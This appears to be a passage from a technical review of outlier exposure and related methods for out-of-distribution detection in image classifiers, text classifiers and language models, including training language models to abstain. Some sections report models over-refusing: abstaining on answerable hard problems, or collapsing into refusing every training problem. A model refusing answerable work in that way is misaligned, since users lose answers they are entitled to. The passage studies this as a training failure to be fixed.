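| Softmax confidence | no | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Independent class outputs | no | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margins | yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | yes | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Outlier exposure improved detection on all three sets, but its gain over softmax confidence on flowers may be overstated. Shah's text gives the softmax AUROC on flowers as 58%. Reversing the direction of the score would turn 41.5% into 58.5%, so one of the two figures may have been calculated with the score reversed.

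Simple alternatives that don't train on outliers came close to outlier exposure on flowers. Independent outputs reached 79.4%. This method replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each disease, so an unfamiliar image can get a low probability for all of them. Shah also scored images by their distance to the five nearest training images in the ordinary classifier's feature space, which gave 81%.

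Shah leaves the reject class out of the comparison and treats its results as an upper bound, because the method is trained on images labelled as outliers. But outlier exposure and energy margins use the same information and the same 1,600 images. The reject class also used independent outputs, and its training restarted from the ImageNet weights instead of fine-tuning the finished leaf classifier. Any of these differences could explain the near-perfect result, and Shah reports no repeated runs. Still, the result is a good reason to try a reject class on a small, specialised task.

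Although flowers resemble leaves, they were not consistently harder to detect than cars. An image that looks very different from the training data to people can still be hard for a network to detect as an outlier.

### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models may reduce the need for auxiliary outliers. CLIP was trained on images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images and needs only a simple classification layer added. Zhang and colleagues compared both with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. CLIP was much better on far outliers but inconclusive on near ones, while DINOv2 was better on both near and far outliers.

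These models still miss many outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks on three outlier sets, and softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the outliers. The table gives some of the results:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD (new classes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| CLIP, large | 68.6% | 54.3% |
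| DINOv2, largest | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Pretraining can also expose a network to the outliers. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped among networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, the source of those outliers, while accuracy on the known classes barely changed. Outside data therefore seems to help even without a loss term that treats it as out-of-distribution, and a benchmark can overstate how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs if its pretraining included the benchmark's outlier classes.

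Neither study trained the large models with auxiliary outliers, so it is unclear whether outlier exposure would help them much. Shah's classifier benefited from it after pretraining, but that network was small and its task was very different from ImageNet classification.

### Cost compared with an ensemble

Outlier exposure takes much less compute than an ensemble. The estimates below assume 100 epochs of ordinary training, ten epochs of fine-tuning, and two outliers for every labelled image. Each fine-tuning step processes three times as many images as an ordinary step, so ten epochs with outliers take about as much compute as 30 ordinary ones.

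| Approach | Training, in ordinary epochs | Passes per input | Networks to store | Needs outliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 100 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Outlier exposure by fine-tuning | 130 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Outlier exposure from the start | 300 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ensemble of five | 500 | 5 | 5 | no |
| Ensemble of five, each fine-tuned with outliers | 650 | 5 | 5 | yes |

Fine-tuning a small network with outlier exposure takes little time. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues needed 14 seconds per epoch on one consumer graphics card, so ten epochs take less than two and a half minutes.

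Post-hoc scores avoid the extra training but can be slower at test time. Zhang and colleagues found that softmax confidence and ReAct added little time to a normal forward pass, while ASH and nearest-neighbour scores could take orders of magnitude longer. A nearest-neighbour score also needs stored features. Storing 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes.

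The larger drawback of outlier exposure is often the work of preparing the data. Someone has to collect the outliers and remove any examples of the known classes, which gets harder as the number of classes grows.

It is harder to say which approach detects outliers better, because none of the benchmark tables above includes an ensemble of separately trained networks. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods measure the wrong thing, because they estimate uncertainty about the model's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as labelled data accumulate and would disappear with unlimited data, even though unknown classes would still exist. In a small experiment, they trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier. Disagreement between models is therefore not a general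 solution, but an ensemble may still detect outliers well with a realistic amount of data.

The two approaches do combine. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction of M networks, its outlier loss can't exceed the average of their individual losses:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\bar p(k\mid x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_m(k\mid x')\Big]$$

This holds because the negative logarithm is convex. Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes. If one network is 97% confident that an outlier is a cat and another is 97% confident that it is a truck, averaging their predictions gives each class only about 49%. Averaging helps less if all the networks learned the same shortcut from the same auxiliary data.

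With an ensemble trained with outlier exposure, the detector should use the confidence or entropy of the average prediction rather than disagreement alone. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement. Suppose five networks with ten classes all give an outlier a uniform output, as outlier exposure intends. The entropy of their average is 2.30 nats, the highest possible, but their disagreement is zero, so a detector that used only disagreement would accept the outlier.

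### Accuracy under covariate shift

Li and colleagues report a drawback that the benchmarks above don't measure. They trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with and without outlier exposure, following the OpenOOD recipe with TIN-597 as the auxiliary outliers and λ = 0.5. Each training step used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers, and they repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes in unfamiliar-looking images by "over 10%" across the datasets tested. These were the nine STL-10 classes that also occur in CIFAR-10, the similar collection CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The paper gives no more precise figure and doesn't say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, so a starting accuracy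 of 80% could have fallen to below 72% or to below 70%.

Either loss would matter. A hospital that buys a scan classifier would usually want it to work on images from a slightly different scanner, not just to become less certain about them. Li and colleagues make a similar point about choosing between detecting a shift and handling it.

They also describe a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but other results don't support this. In nearly the same setup, Zhang and colleagues measured 94.6% with outlier exposure and 95.1% without, and each figure varied by about 0.3 points between runs. In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning with outliers left accuracy almost unchanged, and training with them from the start improved it. Shah's leaf classifier also kept its accuracy. All of these results come from images like the training data, so they don't resolve the concern about covariate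 shift.

Part of the loss may come from this choice of outliers. TIN-597 consists of ImageNet pictures, as do STL-10 and much of CINIC-10, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about ImageNet pictures in general, including those of familiar classes. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which come from the original collection. Repeating the experiment with auxiliary outliers from another source would help separate the effect of the shared source from that of outlier exposure itself.

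The formula for the ideal output suggests how such a loss can arise. Suppose that a blurred dog image has a density of 0.1 in the labelled distribution and 0.4 in the outlier distribution. With λ = 0.5, the probability that the image is in-distribution is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third. An ideal network with ten classes would then give "dog" a probability of 40% and every other class about 7%. It would still classify the image correctly, but the gap between "dog" and the next class would be only a third as large as for a clearly in-distribution image, so a smaller error in a real network's output could change the predicted class.

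The evidence so far comes from one architecture, one set of known classes and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss in other settings is uncertain. The observed loss is still large enough that anyone using outlier exposure should test for it.

### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues also have a more basic objection. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class an input belongs to, whereas detection asks whether the input comes from another source. They argue that confusing the two leads to two kinds of mistake:

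- **Familiar inputs can be ambiguous.** Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with outliers from new classes, uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%.
- **Unfamiliar inputs can get confident predictions.** A small network trained only on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. On striped textures, all the uncertainty scores they tried with ImageNet classifiers did about as well as guessing.

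In their view, outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem because the network still has only known classes to choose from.

The experiments behind both points used networks trained without auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure trains the network not to make confident predictions on outliers, so its confidence depends on how familiar an input is as well as on the label. The objection is therefore too strong for outliers that resemble the auxiliary ones. The problem with ambiguous inputs remains, although a reject class or a separate head that classifies inputs as in- or out-of-distribution avoids it.

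Li and colleagues also describe some errors as irreducible. They trained a linear classifier on the features of existing networks, using both known images and the actual test outliers, and treated its errors as a limit for any detector that uses those features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below perfect. This limit applies to post-hoc scores but not to outlier exposure, which changes the features.

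Li and colleagues also tested the extra class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unseen" class, then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an unseen class works only if its examples are very similar to the outliers the network later receives.

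Two outlier classes are too few to support such a general conclusion. In the 2018 experiments, detection improved considerably when the number of auxiliary classes rose from 10 to 30. Shah's reject class also rejected cars and flowers after training on varied photographs. The results on MNIST and on networks trained with only house numbers fit the weaker claim that outliers unlike any of the auxiliary ones can still go undetected.

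Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. In criticising density models, they point out that this probability depends on how the outliers are distributed, which a detector can't learn from in-distribution data. Auxiliary outliers can supply this information, though imperfectly, so the objection is stronger against scores that use no outside data than against outlier exposure.

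### Training for detection and robustness together

One way to address the loss under covariate shift is to train for both goals, as SCONE does with an energy margin and unlabelled data that include shifted images of known classes. Its gain on shifted digits is encouraging, but MNIST is a very easy task. Shah couldn't test SCONE on apple leaves as planned because the ordinary training already altered the images strongly, and any further change made the leaves unrecognisable. SCONE may therefore be most useful when a system can collect naturally shifted images. It also builds on WOODS, which was the least stable of Shah's methods.

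Data augmentation is simpler than outlier exposure. One such method, AugMix, needs no outliers for training. It raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% on Zhang and colleagues' widened ImageNet test set, which includes altered images of the known classes. It also raised the AUROC on near outliers from 61.2% to 69.7% when used with SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

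Outlier exposure could use the same idea by including altered copies of the labelled images in the classification loss. In the blurred-dog example, suppose these copies raise the labelled density from 0.1 to 0.4. The ideal confidence then rises from 40% to 70%, because blurred dogs are now more common in the labelled data. Li and colleagues used the standard OpenOOD settings and did not test this remedy, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy it would recover. A direct test would add AugMix to both their networks and measure accuracy on the same shifted images.

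## Does the method carry over to text and language models?

Outlier exposure works on text classifiers without any change to the loss. It also works on models that estimate the likelihood of a text or image, if the loss is changed slightly. It has no exact counterpart in a large language model that writes answers, because choosing each token from a uniform distribution would produce gibberish. The closest equivalent is training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

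### Text classifiers

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, on three classification tasks. They then fine-tuned the networks for two epochs with λ = 1, using sentences from Wikipedia (the WikiText-2 collection) as auxiliary outliers. The test outliers came from ten other sources, including restaurant reviews, image captions and emails. False alarms here are the share of in-distribution texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 90% of outliers:

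| Training set | Classes | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 discussion topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 50 types of question | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | positive and negative film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues split the Wikipedia articles into single sentences and filtered out low-quality ones to make the outliers look more like the task's own texts. The choice of collection mattered less; using Project Gutenberg books instead of Wikipedia gave an AUROC of 90.1% for SST.

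Part of the gain on SST is of doubtful value, because one of its outlier test sets, IMDB, also consists of film reviews, which a sentiment classifier could reasonably label as positive or negative. With IMDB as the outliers, false alarms fell from 83% to 33% in the detailed results, whose average matches the Gutenberg run. This counts as a success in the test, although the network learned to reject texts it might have classified correctly.

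Larger models still benefit from outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had one language model write the auxiliary outliers and used them to train another, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, as a classifier with a reject class. One task was to recognise toxic comments (Civil Comments), and another was to recognise unethical chatbot answers (BeaverTails). The table gives the FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted. The last column shows training on real outliers from the same source as the test:

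| Known texts | Test outliers | No outliers, softmax confidence | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | maths problems | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (hate speech) | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | other harms, first group | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | other harms, second group | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

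These results probably overstate how well synthetic outliers would work against unexpected inputs, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate set to imitate each kind of test outlier. There was some transfer, as a model trained on imitations of ToxiGen and the maths problems also rejected all programming problems. Near outliers remained difficult, and on the first BeaverTails group, accuracy on the known classes fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. In tests on Civil Comments, a separate detector worked about as well as the reject class and left the original classifier's accuracy unchanged.

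### Models that estimate likelihood

A density model has no classes, so it has no uniform output to train towards. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared a familiar image x with an outlier x′. If ℓ(x) is the negative log-likelihood of an image and n is its number of pixels, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; n + \ell(x) - \ell(x')\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the outlier's ℓ is higher than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. If the familiar image has an ℓ of 3 units per pixel and a picture of a house number has an ℓ of 2, the loss is 2 units per pixel, and training has to raise the house number's ℓ, lower the familiar image's, or both.

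This loss made the CIFAR-10 density model, PixelCNN++, much better at detecting house numbers. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised its average AUROC over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%. It was still a poor detector of house numbers, because catching 95% of them meant also flagging 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a character. It is therefore a classifier whose classes are the V tokens in its vocabulary, and the uniform loss applies at every position t of an outlier text of length T:

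$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(v\mid x'_{<t})\Big]$$

The detection score is the model's average bits per token, which is higher for less predictable text. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, a uniform prediction gives every word a score of 13.3 bits, however ordinary the sentence.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-level and a character-level language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They then fine-tuned both with Wikipedia as the outlier source and tested them on web text such as emails and blogs. The word model's AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%, and its false alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character model improved less, from an AUROC of 77.5% to 86.3%, and its false alarm rate was still 89%. It had less text to work with in each test sequence, 150 characters (perhaps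 25 to 30 words) compared with 70 words for the word model.

This training would make a model bad at writing about the topics in Wikipedia. It did no harm in 2018 because the models only had to score text.

### Summaries and translations

*AP-OOD* avoids this problem by leaving the language model unchanged and training a small detector on its internal representations. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and earlier detectors averaged these lists over the whole text. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. For example, if a familiar text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an outlier has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0).

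AP-OOD replaces the plain average with many weighted ones. Each learned direction gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. The detector compares each weighted average with the same quantity for the whole training collection and adds up the squared differences to get a distance d². It can learn from familiar texts alone, by making their distances small. With N familiar texts and N′ auxiliary outliers, it minimises

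$$\frac{1}{N+N'}\Big[\sum_{\text{familiar}} d^2(x) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\text{outliers}}\log\big(1-e^{-d^2(x')}\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss of a binary discriminator that gives a text a probability of $e^{-d^2}$ of being in-distribution. An outlier at a squared distance of $d^2 = 0.1$ contributes a loss of 2.35, while one at $d^2 = 3$ contributes 0.05.

The summarisation experiments used a model trained on BBC articles, with general web text as auxiliary outliers. The translation experiments used an English-to-French model, with web pages as auxiliary outliers. These are the average FPR95 values (the share of outliers accepted) for detectors that look only at the input:

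| Task | Auxiliary outliers | Best earlier method | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | none | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Summarisation | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Translation | none | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| Translation | 100,000 | 55.0% | 49.4% |

Even the results from training without outliers depend on some outlier data, because the experimenters used auxiliary outliers to choose the detector's settings. In easy cases, a few outliers can be enough. With eight or more, AP-OOD and most competing methods were nearly perfect on Reddit posts and chat dialogues.

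In translation, training on outliers improved AP-OOD's average result but made detection worse on some kinds of text. It reduced FPR95 from 91% to 12% on text from the Koran, but raised it from 89% to 96% on legal text and from 62% to 80% on medical text. The paper warns that the auxiliary data determine the boundary between in-distribution and outlier inputs, and that this boundary may not suit the outliers a system later receives.

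Checking the input first can also save a lot of time. For a batch of 32 texts, the detector took about 7 milliseconds, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

Without auxiliary outliers, the method also worked on Pythia-160M, a small model of the same general type as today's chatbots. Its average AUROC was 86.7%, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier method. Applying it to large models is harder because their training data are often secret and so broad that it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution.

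### A default answer instead of a uniform output

If a large language model gave equal probability to 100,000 tokens, it would write random fragments of words. A flat prediction also isn't a good sign that the model can't answer a question, because many questions have several good answers and most answers can be worded in several ways. A developer can instead choose a default reply for questions the model can't answer.

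In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why training on a default reply can work. They call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model tends to get it wrong. During fine-tuning, the model can't easily work out the right answers to such questions, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which kind of answer usually goes with them. They predicted that the model would later give the same "blind guess" to other unfamiliar questions. In outlier exposure, every outlier has a uniform target, so the best blind guess is the uniform output.

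Researchers tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with multiple-choice questions, where a uniform output makes sense. When the training answers were evenly spread across A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar questions approached equal probabilities for the four letters. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, the predictions approached 50% for each.

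For trivia questions, they compared three sets of training answers:

- **Correct answers throughout.** The model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions.** The model said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for the same number of random questions.** The model said it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

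The comparison between the last two is strong evidence that the model learned when to abstain, not just to abstain more often. But the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the behaviour carries over to new subjects or formats.

### Reward models

A reward model predicts how good an answer is, and developers use its scores to train other models. It can be wrong about unfamiliar answers too, and Kang and colleagues argue that overly high scores do the most damage because they reward false statements. So they trained a reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built from. Where that pretrained model lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly wrong. The unfamiliar training examples therefore mostly had low scores, and the reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers a low score by default.

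A model trained with this reward model to write biographies got 64% of its stated facts right, compared with 53% for one trained with a standard reward model. For plots of films and books, the shares were 80% and 54%. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which probably differed more from the answers it later scored than the other reward model's training data did. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-matched training data and not from the low default.

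Abbas and colleagues started with a trained reward model that scored the better answer higher in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning comparisons. They added a head that classifies inputs as in- or out-of-distribution and trained it on synthetic outliers. The head distinguished chat from reasoning with 94.8% accuracy, so a developer could use it to discard the reward model's scores for reasoning. This test was fairly easy because the reasoning examples were code and mathematics, which look very different from chat.

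### Rewards and the threshold for answering

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60%. When they also gave −3 for abstaining, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining, and the model guessed.

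*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) scores a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −w (the paper writes the penalty as λ) and an abstention 0. The model should therefore answer only when its certainty is above w/(1 + w), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. This threshold works like the confidence threshold in an ordinary detector, but it is built into training, so changing it usually means training again.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied what happens when abstaining never earns a reward. Training four models on maths problems in this way nearly eliminated their refusals of unanswerable questions. As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the problems with versions that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were:

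| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered competition problems | refusals | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | refusals | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | accuracy | 57% | 50% |

The share of unanswerable problems acts much like the outlier weight λ. Suppose a question is unanswerable with probability q, and the model would solve it with probability s if it were answerable. The expected reward is (1 − q)s for answering and q for abstaining, so abstaining is better when q/(1 − q) > s. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model has no further clues about which ones, it does better to abstain whenever s is below about 11%. We should therefore expect it to refuse some hard problems that are answerable. These refusals correspond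 to a detector's false alarms and may explain part of the lost accuracy.

The result on factual questions is less impressive than it looks, because all the answerable test questions were about mathematics and a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The remedy also failed on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model afterwards refused only 1% of the altered problems and still lost ten points on AMC 2023.

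### Collapse into constant refusal

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, train a model to abstain without needing unanswerable questions. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, so a model that knows its probability p of being correct should answer when p > c. This reward causes a problem if it is applied before the model has learned the task. If c is 0.4, a model that solves 20% of problems can double its average reward by always abstaining, and it then hardly ever produces a correct answer to learn from.

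This happened to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which ended up abstaining on every training problem. Similarly, the apple-leaf classifier's predictions became nearly uniform on the leaves themselves when λ was too high.

Arora and colleagues prevent the collapse by maximising a different quantity for each problem, where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ that of an error:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

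The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, which pushes the model to keep trying. If an answer to a problem succeeds with probability s, the best policy is to answer every time when s is at least c, and (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time otherwise. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, whereas under the original reward it should never answer.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on several values of c at once, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. The 79.1% error rate is partly due to the least cautious instruction, which told the model to attempt an answer even if unsure.

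### Unfamiliar questions are not outside data

The analogy with outlier exposure is weakest in what counts as an outlier. A photograph of a teapot is an outlier for any animal classifier, but whether a question is unfamiliar depends on what a particular language model has learned. A developer has to test that model to label the questions, and the labels go out of date if it learns more. Training on a model's own mistakes also has a different goal, which is to reduce likely errors whether or not the question is out of distribution.

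Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, use such mistakes to train what amounts to a reject class for tokens. They add an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and continue training on ordinary text. When the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the new one:

$$u = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_v p(v)}\right)$$

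If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and its top prediction 40%, the new token gets 37.5% of the target. When the top prediction is right, an extra penalty discourages the model from predicting the new token.

With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 52.0% to 72.5% on TriviaQA, without reducing the number of correct answers. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the share rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the model answered only about a quarter of the questions, and correct answers fell from 35.5% to 20.5% of all questions. The method did not work on the two smallest models, which lost most of their correct answers.

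Evidence is mixed on whether abstention carries over to new kinds of question. Arora and colleagues' maths model also abstained more appropriately on unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects when told to be cautious. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model gave better refusals on two benchmarks it had not trained on. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites large evaluations in which current models still abstain poorly, and earlier findings that fine-tuning on example answers often fails to carry over between subjects.

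Language models can also learn to abstain only when a particular cue is present, much as image networks can learn to recognise an outlier dataset. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Removing this instruction from all the test prompts reduced accuracy on unanswerable questions to zero. Shi and colleagues added a similar instruction to every question, so their models may depend on it too.

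A separate component may be more reliable than retraining the language model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Retraining with reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement. A separately trained selector, which decides whether to release each answer, did better than a threshold on the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the threshold, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. The selector also beat the threshold on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but answering nothing would have scored higher than either under the study's scoring.
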